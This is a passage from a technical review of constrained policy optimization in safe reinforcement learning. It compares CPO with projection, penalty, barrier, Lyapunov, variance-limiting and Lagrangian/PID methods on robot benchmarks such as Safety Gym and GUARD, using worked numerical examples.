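Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on 18 tasks with a limit of 25. The tasks combine three robots, three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. Point is the simple robot from this report's first example. Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each method had three training runs per task, or 18 per robot.

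CPO broke the limit on nearly all the tasks. The table shows the results at the end of training, relative to PPO without a cost limit. A violation of 1 means a method exceeded the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO did, and 0 means it met the limit.

| Robot | Controls | Violation, CPO | Violation, TRPO | Violation, Lagrangian (PPO / TRPO) | Return, CPO | Return, Lagrangian (PPO / TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
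| Point | 2 | 0.353 | 0.975 | 0.054 / 0.014 | 1.005 | 0.348 / 0.565 |
| Car | 2 | 0.361 | 0.909 | 0.004 / 0.022 | 0.794 | 0.373 / 0.374 |
| Doggo | 12 | 1.065 | 1.513 | 0.021 / 0.019 | 0.552 | 0.0 / 0.054 |

For example, if unconstrained PPO had a cost of 105 per episode, 80 over the limit, a violation of 0.353 would mean a cost of about 53.

On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO did, even though PPO was trained without a limit. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because CPO extends TRPO, and TRPO was much less safe than PPO on this robot. CPO removed about 64% of TRPO's excess cost on Point, 60% on Car and 30% on Doggo. So CPO did worse on the complex robot, but it also exceeded the limit on the two simple ones.

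The Lagrangian methods met the limit on Doggo almost exactly but earned practically no reward, while CPO kept much of the reward and broke the limit. A robot can easily be safe if it makes no progress towards its goals, so meeting the limit doesn't show that the Lagrangian methods solved the task. Unconstrained training did teach Doggo to walk, but Ray and colleagues conclude that all the constrained methods they tested struggled to learn safe walking.

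The table covers only the end of training, but the Lagrangian methods also had lower cost rates than CPO over the whole of training. Averaged over all 18 tasks, their rates were 0.245 and 0.265 times PPO's, compared with 0.646 for CPO. This comparison is relevant because the 2017 paper had criticised its Lagrangian baseline mainly for violations during training.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, describes the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam was first author of the CPO paper and joint first author of the Safety Gym paper. He knew CPO well and had no obvious reason to make it look bad, so a careless test is less likely to explain the result than if the paper had come from a rival.

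### Nine robots in GUARD

Zhao and colleagues compared CPO with other methods on nine robots in their benchmark, GUARD. Every robot attempted four tasks among fixed hazards: reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing targets and defending an area. Each robot also attempted the goal task among "ghosts", hazards that move towards it. The researchers trained each method twice on every combination of robot, task and hazard type, always with a cost limit of zero.

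They conclude that CPO and a close variant keep reward near TRPO's level but lose safety on high-dimensional robots. In the goal task with fixed hazards, CPO reduced Point's final cost from TRPO's 7.5 to 3.2 with almost no loss of reward. On the four-legged ant, CPO's cost was 8.1 and TRPO's was 8.0, so the constraint had no visible effect. A Lagrangian method reduced the ant's cost to 2.8 but earned a reward of only 35, compared with CPO's 60.

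When Zhao and colleagues ordered all the robots by complexity, they were surprised to find no discernible trend in reward or cost for any class of method. They still write that CPO-type methods have difficulty beyond "a certain threshold" of complexity, but they don't specify the threshold.

The full results suggest a different pattern. The first three cost columns below show final costs in the goal task with fixed hazards. The last column shows the median ratio of CPO's cost rate over all of training to TRPO's, taken over the five sets of tasks.

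| Robot | Controls | Own sensor readings | TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO's cost rate relative to TRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 54% |
| Swimmer | 2 | 20 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Arm3 (three joints) | 3 | 67 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 2.1 | 54% |
| Drone | 4 | 20 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 6 | 25 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 86% |
| Arm6 (six joints) | 6 | 97 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 54% |
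| Humanoid | 8 | 30 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 94% |
| Ant | 8 | 36 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Walker (two legs) | 10 | 34 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 84% |

(The paper's text gives the hopper five controls and the humanoid six, but its detailed lists contain six and eight.)

CPO made the least difference on the four robots with legs. But it nearly halved the cost rate of Arm6, which has more sensor readings than any other robot, so the number of readings can't be the main factor. Arm3 and Arm6 are the closest thing in GUARD to a controlled comparison because they are similar machines with different numbers of joints. CPO's final cost, averaged over the five sets of tasks, was 16.5 on Arm3 and 16.4 on Arm6. The comparison is imperfect because Arm6 learned some tasks much less well. In the goal task with fixed hazards, CPO earned a reward of 16.3 on Arm3 but only 4.4 on Arm6.

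Whether a robot has legs doesn't fully explain the results either. In the defence task, TRPO's final cost was 27 for the hopper, 46 for the ant and 52 for the walker, and CPO's costs were 61% to 72% lower. Across all 45 combinations, CPO's median final cost was 39% of TRPO's where TRPO's cost was above 20, and 82% elsewhere. Random variation probably accounts for some of this difference, because a TRPO cost that is high by chance makes CPO look better. But CPO may also do worse when costs are rare because it has too few examples to learn from. Most of the legged robots' costs outside the defence task were low to begin with.

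### What a limit of zero tests

With a limit of zero, any policy that ever enters a hazard is over the limit. CPO therefore has no slack and spends practically all of training trying to recover. This is a very different test from keeping a robot near a limit of 10 or 25.

All 45 of CPO's final costs in GUARD were below 23, and therefore below Safety Gym's limit of 25. In ten of those cases, TRPO's cost was above 25. These results don't prove that CPO would have respected a limit of 25, because GUARD's tasks differ from Safety Gym's and CPO was aiming for zero. They do show that "losing safety" in GUARD often meant failing to reduce a cost of about 8 unsafe steps in an episode of up to 1,000.

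Simple robots also exceed a cost limit of zero. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), which shares several authors with GUARD, tested CPO and four other methods on Point, the swimmer and the drone. None of the five came near zero cost. The paper attributes this to the methods limiting total expected cost, and proposes limiting the cost of the worst single step instead. A complex robot's failure to reach zero is therefore weak evidence that its complexity is the cause.

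### Failures on simple robots and successes on complex ones

Other studies used positive limits and also found no simple relationship between dimension and violations. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods, using the same networks for all three. It lists five tasks: three from Safety Gym with Point or Car, and the circle task with a point robot and an ant. It reports that CPO broke the limit in "all four tasks" but doesn't explain what happened to the fifth. Whichever task is missing, at least three of the four failures involved a simple robot, and at least one was on the circle task, where CPO had done well in 2017.

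*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CPO could fail on harder Safety Gym tasks. Its example is the Car robot, which has only two controls. When the robot's policy was over the cost limit, CPO's recovery step failed to reduce the cost. Sampling noise could cause this, because it makes a recovery step reduce the cost by less than CPO predicts.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, CPO learned a safe policy for the humanoid on the circle task, as did every other method they tested except one Lagrangian method. CPO significantly violated the limit with the ant, but the task was too different to show which robot makes CPO more likely to break its limits. These results therefore don't clearly support the paper's claim that the error from CPO's convex approximation is more serious in large and complex systems.

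CPO also had some success in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), where a robot learned to move an object to a new place. At three different strengths of the safety constraint, CPO caused fewer violations on average than TRPO did with or without a cost penalty. It still caused fewer after training, and all the policies completed the task at least 95% of the time. However, CPO learned more slowly, and the comparison with TRPO doesn't show whether CPO stayed within its cost limit.

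### What else changed between the studies

Dimension alone can't explain why the Safety Gym results contradicted the 2017 results. CPO failed to stay within its limit on Safety Gym's Point robot, which has as many controls as the point mass on which CPO followed its limit almost exactly in 2017.

One likely reason is that Safety Gym's Point had far longer episodes than the 2017 point mass and far fewer of them per batch, both of which make CPO's predictions less accurate.

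But the 2017 humanoid had 1,000-step episodes too, with only 50 per batch, and CPO still kept its shaped cost near the limit. At least three other differences could explain why:

- **Layout.** In the circle task, the edges of the safe strip never move, and cost depends on a single coordinate of the robot's position. Safety Gym rearranges the hazards at the start of every episode, so the robot has to learn a general way of avoiding them from its sensors. Ray and colleagues themselves infer that their tasks are harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded.
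- **Network size.** Safety Gym's policies had more than seven times as many parameters as the humanoid's, which can increase the sampling error.
- **Cost shaping.** The humanoid's training used it and Safety Gym's version of CPO did not. Its absence probably made the violations larger, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 2017 ant came close to its limits without it.

Within Safety Gym, CPO and the Lagrangian methods used the same tasks and networks and had no shaping, so these differences don't explain the gap between them. A better explanation is how each method responds to a persistent error. If CPO underestimates the cost of every update by a similar amount, it can stay above the limit indefinitely. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty for as long as the measured cost is too high, so it eventually corrects for the same error.

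Tuning could also have favoured one algorithm over another. The 2017 paper reports only two learning rates for its Lagrangian baseline, so a better-tuned baseline might have overshot less. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results may not show any of them at its best.

GUARD's settings may have handicapped CPO particularly on complex robots. Zhao and colleagues used the same weight in the advantage estimate for all nine robots, though their paper lists it as 0.95 in one place and 0.97 in another. Both values lie between 0.92, which worked for the larger robots in 2017, and 1, which did not, so the weight may have been too high for some of GUARD's robots. They also trained the ant and the walker for five times as many steps as the other robots, so the robots differed in training time as well as complexity.

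Many of GUARD's individual figures are also unreliable, because each combination was run only twice. For example, when the Point robot chased targets, CPO's final cost was 43% higher than TRPO's, but its cost rate over all of training was 7% lower. GUARD was built partly on Safety Gym's code, so a flaw in the shared code could have affected both sets of results.

### How to isolate the effect of dimension

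A clean test would add observations or controls without changing the robot's task. For example, a researcher could give the 2017 point mass 93 extra sensor readings of pure random noise. It would then have as many inputs as the humanoid, and its policy would grow from about 2,800 parameters to 8,700. The robot's movements, the cost and the best safe policy would stay the same.

To test the effect of the number of controls separately, the researcher could replace the robot's driving motor with five smaller ones whose outputs add up to the same force. The researcher would have to scale the random noise in each motor to keep the total noise the same. A third version could change only the length of the episodes.

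Experimenters should also run each version with several batch sizes to help identify what causes the violations. By the sampling-error formula from the previous section, the 93 extra readings would raise the worst misprediction of cost by about 77%, and a batch about three times as large would cancel this increase. If the extra violations disappeared with the larger batch, sampling noise would be the likely cause. If they remained however large the batch was, the cause would have to be something else, such as the curvature of the true cost or errors in the critic.

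An experiment to test this would need a cost limit above zero that the robot can meet while still earning reward. It should measure the true cost without shaping and report each training run separately. Comparing predicted and actual costs after each update would show directly whether the predictions get less accurate as the number of state and action dimensions grows.

None of the studies above does this. In the nearest comparison, between GUARD's two robot arms, CPO's cost is no higher with six joints than with three. But CPO didn't learn equally well on both arms, and neither had a positive cost limit.

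Collecting enough data used to be a serious obstacle, but faster simulation has made it much easier. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, rebuilt Safety Gym tasks so that many copies of a robot can train at once on a graphics processor or similar chip. Their work concerns the amount of data, not the complexity of the robot. It includes a formula for the safety margin needed to cover sampling error in the measured cost:

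margin = √( 2S² log(2/p) / E ) + 7R log(2/p) / (3(E−1))

Here E is the number of independent samples, S is their standard deviation, R is the largest possible value and p is the accepted probability of error. Suppose each sample is the cost of a complete 1,000-step episode, so R is 1,000, and take S = 40 and p = 0.05. With 30 episodes, as in Safety Gym's batches for Point and Car, the margin is about 317. Even a batch with no unsafe steps would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy met a limit of 25. With 32,000 episodes, the margin falls to about 0.9.

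## Can the trust-region method be repaired?

CPO can exceed its cost limit because its subproblem has no solution, cost is not linear in the step, the new policy visits different states, or the batch is noisy. Each method in this section changes the update to address one or two of these causes. Two of the methods also replace the average-cost constraint with a stricter one.

### Projection after the reward step

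*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tsung-Yen Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits CPO's update into two steps. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes TRPO's step, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linear cost constraint. With one cost limit, this projection always has a solution because it is allowed to leave the trust region.

In the two-parameter example with a slack of −0.5, PCPO's first step is (0.085, 0.113), which the projection changes to (0.085, 0.05). The predicted reward gain is 0.45, versus 0.60 for CPO, because PCPO does not use the room that the projection frees in the trust region. If the policy starts 2 units over its limit, CPO's recovery step leaves it 0.59 over. PCPO steps to (0.085, −0.2), which should bring the policy back to the limit at once, but that step's KL divergence is 0.024, more than twice δ.

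For a policy that starts within its limit, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as CPO's. For a policy that starts v units over the limit, δ + v²/(2s) replaces δ in the bound, where s = bᵀH⁻¹b as before. If ε stays the same, the allowed excess in the example is about 1.7 times CPO's for v = 2 and about 7 times for v = 10. The proof assumes a convex constraint set and treats KL divergence as symmetric, which is approximately true for small steps.

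PCPO still relies on the linear model of cost, and its longer steps can increase the model's error. With the extra curvature of 100, the step that starts 2 units over the limit would end 2.36 units over. PCPO has no line search to catch such errors. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. This makes the reward step a tenth as long but does not restrict the projection.

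"Nearest" can mean nearest in KL divergence or in ordinary distance between parameters. The KL projection requires H⁻¹b, and Yang and colleagues warn that a poorly estimated H can send the correction in a bad direction, especially when the policy has many parameters. The ordinary-distance projection avoids this problem but can change behaviour much more. If H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100 and b = (1, 1), lowering the predicted cost by 0.1 results in a KL divergence of 0.005 with the KL projection and 0.126 with the ordinary-distance projection.

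The ordinary projection can also stop at a poor policy. Suppose the policy is at its cost limit, with the same H and b as before and g = (1, 100). The reward step then points along (1, 1), and the projection cancels it completely. But lowering the first parameter and raising the second by the same small amount would increase reward without changing the predicted cost.

When there are several constraints, PCPO projects onto each in turn, which cannot help if they conflict. In the earlier example with two opposite cost gradients, the second parameter would alternate between −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely.

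### A penalty that keeps every update solvable

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO) keeps the trust region and moves the cost limit into the objective. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

surrogate reward − σ · max(0, surrogate cost − d)

within a KL limit. Every policy in the trust region is now an allowed solution, including the current one, so the problem can never be empty.

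The penalty is *exact*, which means that a finite σ gives the same solution as the original constraint, provided σ is at least as large as the multiplier ν. In the two-parameter example, ν is 0.29 for a slack of −0.5 and 0.70 for a policy 1 unit over its limit. The required σ grows without bound as the excess approaches 1.41, where CPO's subproblem becomes infeasible.

Beyond that point, σ determines how the update trades reward against recovery. When the policy is 2 units over the limit, σ = 1 gives the step (0.063, −0.126), which lowers cost by 1.26 and reward by 0.32, while CPO's recovery step lowers them by 1.41 and 0.57. With σ = 0.3, the update would instead raise the cost of a policy already over its limit.

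Sun and colleagues analyze a stricter version of FCPO, which adds a worst-case error margin for changes in the visited states to both surrogates. They prove that with a large enough σ, a feasible policy stays feasible and its reward never falls, while an infeasible policy never gets worse. This holds because the update can always keep the old policy, whose error margin is zero. But the practical algorithm, like TRPO, replaces the error margins with a KL limit to allow larger steps. It still solves the problem of empty subproblems, but it remains exposed to changes in the visited states and to sampling noise.

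### A barrier inside the trust region

CPO's cost limit has no effect on a step until the step would reach it. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic and colleagues propose Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which makes the trust region itself narrower as the policy approaches its limit. For one constraint, the practical algorithm replaces the KL divergence with

D = KL + β [ a − (m − a) log( m / (m − a) ) ]

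Here m is the margin, d − J_C(π), and a is the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts. The weight β was 1 in the main experiments. The bracketed barrier term is zero if the predicted cost stays the same, and the algorithm treats it as infinite if the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The table gives the term's value for a predicted rise of 0.5 and the largest rise the barrier alone would allow with β = 1 and δ = 0.01.

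| Margin m | Barrier term for a rise of 0.5 | Largest allowed rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.14 |

When the margin m falls from 10 to 1, the barrier term for a rise of a = 0.5 grows by a factor of about twelve. The term is close to a²/(2m) when the rise is small relative to the margin, and that approximation would give a factor of ten. The actual factor is larger because a rise of 0.5 is half of the smaller margin, where the approximation is less accurate.

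These values depend on the units of cost, because the barrier term scales with the cost and the KL divergence does not. In their theory, Milosevic and colleagues multiply expected costs by 1−γ, which at γ = 0.995 would make every barrier term 200 times smaller for the same policies. Setting β = 1 can therefore give a strong barrier or a negligible one.

The ideal version of C-TRPO uses the new policy's true cost and compares the two policies in the opposite order. If m′ is the new policy's margin, the barrier term is m log(m/m′) − (m − m′). This term becomes infinite as m′ approaches zero, so the ideal trust region contains only safe policies, and exact updates from a safe starting policy would never break the limit.

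The practical version loses this property for two reasons. It predicts cost using the old policy's states, so the true cost can be higher. Its barrier also has a finite value, m, at the limit, so a step may go all the way to the predicted limit once the margin is below δ/β. Milosevic and colleagues write in one proof that the practical barrier becomes infinite there. This holds for the logarithmic barrier they also mention, but not for the function they use in their experiments.

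To compute a step, C-TRPO approximates the barrier by a quadratic and solves

maximise g·x
subject to ½xᵀHx + (β/2m)(b·x)² ≤ δ

C-TRPO has no separate cost constraint, and its ellipsoid is flatter in the direction that changes cost. If a policy goes over its limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost is at most 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. Without this rule, the algorithm can get stuck at the limit, where the barrier allows almost no change in cost.

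The next table compares the methods in the two-parameter example, assuming each one solves its linear and quadratic approximations exactly. "True cost" includes the extra curvature of 100, which comes entirely from changes in the visited states, so a line search would not detect it. Costs are relative to the limit.

| Method | Reward change, starting 0.5 under | Predicted cost | True cost | Reward change, starting 2 over | Predicted cost | True cost |
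|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +0.60 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.57 | +0.59 | +1.59 |
| PCPO | +0.45 | 0 | +0.49 | −0.55 | 0 | +2.36 |
| FCPO, σ = 1 | +0.60 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.32 | +0.74 | +1.74 |
| C-TRPO, β = 1 | +0.43 | −0.49 | +0.50 | −0.57 | +0.59 | +1.59 |

C-TRPO's barrier halves the violation in the first case because the step uses almost none of the predicted margin, but the barrier does not correct the error in the prediction.

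The worst-case bound improves only slightly. It has the same form as CPO's, but the barrier uses part of δ, which leaves less for the KL divergence. In the example with a margin of 10, the barrier uses about 13% of δ, which lowers the allowed excess by about 7%.

Milosevic and colleagues prove much more about an idealised process in which the policy changes continuously and every gradient is exact. A policy that starts safe stays safe, and its reward converges to the highest that any safe policy can achieve. Near the limit, the barrier slows the approach in proportion to the remaining margin, so the margin shrinks exponentially without reaching zero. The best safe policy is still reachable because the barrier changes how the algorithm measures distance but leaves the objective unchanged. Convergence to a global optimum is possible because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure.

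This proof requires finitely many states and actions, and parameters that can represent every possible policy, as a small table of action probabilities can. A network for the humanoid does not meet this requirement. The proof also fails for finite steps. If the margin shrinks at a rate equal to its size, a step of 0.1 time units removes a tenth of it, but a step of 2 units goes past the limit. Adding random errors to the cost estimates for an ant robot also increased total violations during training.

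### How much safety comes from recovery steps?

CPO's safety might come mainly from its recovery steps rather than its cost constraint. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) tested this with a simple method called BACKTRACK. If the latest policy is within the cost limit, BACKTRACK maximises reward inside a trust region and ignores cost. If the policy is over the limit, it minimises cost and ignores reward.

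They trained each method on 12 Safety Gym tasks and measured the share of policies during training that exceeded the limit. This share averaged nearly 100% for unconstrained PPO, 46% for BACKTRACK and 37% for CPO, so the switching rule alone achieved about 85% of CPO's improvement over PPO. Four of the tasks used the Doggo robot, which earned almost no reward with either method. Without those four, the averages were 68% for BACKTRACK and 55% for CPO, and the switching rule accounted for about 72% of the improvement.

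The results of Sikchi and colleagues support the claim that recovery explains most of CPO's performance, which is weaker than their conclusion that recovery is sufficient to explain it. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than CPO on nine tasks and fewer on only one. It also differed from CPO in using a deterministic policy and the trust region of the paper's own method.

Counting unsafe policies is also a poor way to compare the two methods, and measuring how far each one exceeds the limit would be more informative. CPO's updates often target the limit exactly, so errors equally likely in either direction would put half of its policies over. BACKTRACK would have a similar share over the limit even without errors. In the two-parameter example, where CPO would have no violations, BACKTRACK's reward steps raise cost by 1.13 and its recovery steps lower it by 1.41, so about 44% of its policies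 would be over the limit.

In the C-TRPO experiments, Milosevic and colleagues added their 80% recovery rule to CPO, which reduced CPO's total violations. C-TRPO without this rule still had smaller total violations than CPO with it, so changing the ordinary update helps, as does better recovery.

### A cost limit at every state

The main proposal of Sikchi and colleagues, called LBPO, targets the error from changing states. It builds on earlier work by Chow and colleagues that uses *Lyapunov functions*, which here are upper bounds on future cost from each state. These functions turn a limit on the whole episode into a limit at each state:

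Ā(s) ≤ (1−γ)(d − J_C(π)) for every state s

In CPO's proof, Ā(s) is the new policy's expected cost advantage at state s. If Ā(s) is at most (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)) at every state, then by the exact formula for the change in cost, the new policy's cost can rise by at most d − J_C(π), whichever states it visits. This is the margin between the cost limit d and the current policy's cost J_C(π). With γ = 0.995 and a margin of 10, Ā(s) can be at most 0.05 at each state.

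This condition would have prevented the violation on the ledge. The old policy's cost is 1 and the limit is 2.5, which leaves a margin of 1.5, or 0.15 for each of the ten markers. At the first marker, the probability of continuing can rise from 0.5 to 0.575. At the tenth, where continuing is far more dangerous, it can rise only to about 0.5001. If the robot uses the full allowance at every marker, its true cost is about 1.33. The update is safe but cautious, because the condition divides the margin among ten decisions and the robot usually turns back after one or two.

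The practical LBPO does not enforce this condition everywhere. It averages a logarithmic barrier over the visited states and then uses only the barrier's gradient at the current policy. That is equivalent to subtracting cost from reward with a weight of

β / ((1−γ)(d − J_C(π)))

With γ = 0.995 and β = 0.005, the value that worked best in most of the paper's tasks, the weight is 1 divided by the margin, so it rises from 0.1 at a margin of 10 to 10 at a margin of 0.1. This makes LBPO cautious near the limit, and it had far fewer unsafe policies than CPO, but the computed step is not guaranteed to satisfy the condition at each state. The barrier is also undefined for a policy already over its limit, so LBPO must start from a safe policy. The researchers obtained one by first training on cost alone.

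### Limiting the spread or the tail of cost

A policy can satisfy all the constraints above and still have a few disastrous episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds d. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ below d and standard deviation S:

P(C > d) ≤ S² / (S² + (d − μ)²)

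This probability is at most p if μ + S√(1/p − 1) ≤ d. For p = 0.05, this condition requires the mean to be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the limit.

The earlier policy, which has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten, has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. With a limit of 25 and p = 0.05, the constraint allows a standard deviation of at most 3.4 at this mean, so it rules this policy out. It also rules out some harmless policies, such as one with a cost of 0 or 20, each half of the time, which never exceeds the limit but has a standard deviation of 10.

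CPO's surrogates work with costs that add up over an episode, and a variance does not add up this way. Tangri and Calliess therefore include the cost so far, y, in the state and add an extra cost at each step. Without discounting, this extra cost is c² + 2yc for a step with cost c. If each unsafe step has cost 1, the first adds 1, the second 3, and the twenty-fifth 49, for a total of 625, the square of 25. An unsafe step therefore adds more in an episode that has already had many of them.

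If no update within the trust region can bring the mean cost within its limit, the algorithm only reduces the mean cost. If the mean cost can meet its limit but the Cantelli constraint can't be met, the update comes as close to meeting that constraint as possible. Tangri and Calliess state that none of their updates guarantees the limit on probability. Their worst-case bound applies only when both constraints can be met, and it ignores estimation errors. The bound contains CPO's factor √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², multiplied by 1/p − 1 and by the largest expected advantage in squared cost. With γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01, p = 0.05 and an advantage of 1, that term alone is about 107,000, while the square of a cost limit of 25 is 625.

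Rare accidents remain hard to detect. If every accident-free episode has zero cost, a batch without an accident gives an estimated mean and standard deviation of zero for the cost.

*SteinGate* uses a comparison with a safe reference instead. The designer specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs: how often the cost should be zero, how often it may reach the limit, and how it should vary in between. The algorithm then measures how much the costs of recent episodes differ from this reference, using a quantity called *Stein discrepancy* that it can calculate directly from samples. The result is an upper bound:

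current risk ≤ reference risk + B × discrepancy

The constant B depends on the reference and on the chosen measure of risk. Suppose the reference risk is 0.02, B is 2 and the acceptable risk is 0.10. A discrepancy of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.08, so the algorithm continues to improve reward. A discrepancy of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.12, which exceeds 0.10, so the algorithm switches to reducing cost alone. This rule is similar to BACKTRACK's but has a stricter test for when to switch.

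The paper also proves that an update can keep the risk within budget with high probability if the policy changes little enough. But the guarantee applies to costs after the algorithm caps them at the limit. With a limit of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 1,000 count the same, so the method controls how often violations happen but not how bad they are. Also, if the reference is so badly chosen that no policy can produce its costs, the discrepancy stays high, and the test cannot distinguish this mismatch from real danger.

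### Averaged convex surrogates

Yu and colleagues address noise and curvature over the whole of training instead of trying to make each update safe. At update k, their algorithm estimates the cost and its gradient b from as little as one episode and builds a convex model around the current parameters θₖ:

Mₖ(θ) = estimated cost + b·(θ − θₖ) + τ|θ − θₖ|²

It then averages this model with the earlier ones:

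M̄ₖ = (1 − ρₖ) M̄ₖ₋₁ + ρₖ Mₖ

The algorithm treats reward the same way. It solves the problem defined by the two averaged models and moves the policy a fraction ηₖ of the way to the solution.

Averaging reduces noise more as ρₖ shrinks. In the paper's experiment, ρₖ was ⅔k^(−2/3), or about 0.0067 at update 1,000. If the cost of a single episode had a standard deviation of 40 and the policy barely changed, the averaged cost would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. CPO discards its batch after each update, so it doesn't get this noise reduction.

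The average also contains models built around older policies, which may be out of date. The theory therefore requires ηₖ/ρₖ to approach zero, so that the policy eventually changes much more slowly than the average refreshes. The sums of ηₖ and of ρₖ must be infinite, so that learning doesn't stop too early, and the sums of their squares must be finite, so that noise dies out. In the experiment, ηₖ was ⅔k^(−3/4) and the ratio ηₖ/ρₖ was k^(−1/12). That ratio falls only to 0.56 after 1,000 updates and would be 0.32 after a million.

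Suppose the policies converge to some θ*. Since the policy moves ever more slowly, the averaged models end up with the true cost, reward and gradients at θ*. θ* must also solve the final convex problem, because otherwise the algorithm would keep moving towards the solution. At a solution where the cost limit is active, the reward gradient equals a multiplier times the cost gradient. The quadratic terms don't affect this condition, because their gradients are zero at θ*. The same condition therefore holds for the original problem, which makes θ* a stationary point. The proof therefore works for any positive τ, even one that badly underestimates the true curvature, but it requires that some policy strictly satisfy the final convex constraint.

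A one-parameter example shows how a sequence of policies can converge and still be unsafe along the way. Suppose reward rises with θ, the cost is θ², and the limit is 1. The policy starts at θ = 0.5, τ is 0.1, the data are exact, and each update goes all the way to the solution of the newest model. The first update goes to θ = 1.20, where the cost is 1.44, or 44% over the limit. The second goes to about 1.015, with a cost of 1.03, and the third to almost exactly 1, as the sequence converges to the best feasible policy. Moving only a tenth of the way to each solution would avoid the violation here. The theorem requires a small enough initial step but doesn't specify how small, and noise in real data could still push the policy over the limit.

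The proof shows that the long-run upper limit of the cost is at most d, with probability 1. A run could have a cost ten times d for the first 10,000 updates and still satisfy this. A stationary point may also be far from the best policy, for example if a robot has learned to go round a hazard on the longer side and every small change makes its route worse. If training starts with the cost above d, the proof also assumes that the policy cannot get stuck at an unsafe point where no small change reduces the cost.

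CPO's bound covers every solvable update but does not show where the policies will converge. The theorem of Yu and colleagues shows where they converge but gives no such bound on the updates along the way, so it supports safe convergence but not safe exploration.

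## How do methods without the convex subproblem enforce constraints?

CPO solves a small convex problem at every update to recompute ν, the multiplier on the cost constraint. Most alternatives store ν and adjust it gradually. Others alternate between raising reward and cutting cost, or train a network to recognise danger in advance. Few of these methods have a guarantee that covers every policy during training, and the practical algorithms only approximate the steps on which those guarantees depend.

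### Lagrangian methods and their lag

A Lagrangian method replaces the cost limit with an adjustable penalty and tries to solve

max over π, min over ν ≥ 0, of J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds its limit, raising ν keeps lowering this expression, so the inner minimum is minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the minimum is its reward J(π). The policy that maximizes this minimum is therefore the best feasible policy. In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy for the current ν and adjusting ν, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below, in proportion to the difference.

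Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25, and each policy update changes its cost by 20(1 − ν), so the cost rises while ν is below 1 and falls while ν is above 1. Training starts with a cost of 20 and ν = 0, and the learning rate for ν is 0.02. At each update, the program measures the current cost, adjusts ν and then changes the policy.

| Update | ν, ordinary rule | New cost | ν with proportional term | New cost |
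|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 54 | 0.90 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 56 | 1.32 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 46 | 1.28 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 28 | 1.16 | 27 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost exceeds the limit after the first update, but the multiplier ν does not pass 1 until the fourth. By then the cost has reached 56. The multiplier also falls slowly, so the sixth update lowers the cost to 8 and gives up reward unnecessarily. The rule does not damp this cycle, so the cost keeps oscillating around the limit.

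Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary rule makes ν proportional to the sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for the latest change in cost:

ν = max(0, K_I × sum of excesses + K_P × current excess + K_D × change in cost)

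The right-hand columns of the table use K_I = 0.02, K_P = 0.04 and K_D = 0. The proportional term raises ν to 0.90 as soon as the program measures a cost of 40, so the cost peaks at 42 and then settles towards 25. Setting K_D to 0.005 would add 0.10 to ν in response to the jump from 20 to 40, and the cost would stop rising at 40.

The three weights need tuning because the right values depend on how strongly the policy responds to the penalty. If the robot's cost changed by 60(1 − ν) at each update instead of 20(1 − ν), the same proportional term would make the swings grow. This may help explain why the evidence for PID control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best Safety Gym results at the time, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID method and TRPO with an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning.

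### Why a suitable penalty exists

Lagrangian methods assume that some fixed penalty ν ≥ 0 leads to the best feasible policy. Let D(ν) be the highest value of J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d) that any policy can reach. D(ν) is never below the best feasible reward, but in a nonconvex problem its minimum over ν could be well above that reward. The difference between this minimum and the best feasible reward is the *duality gap*.

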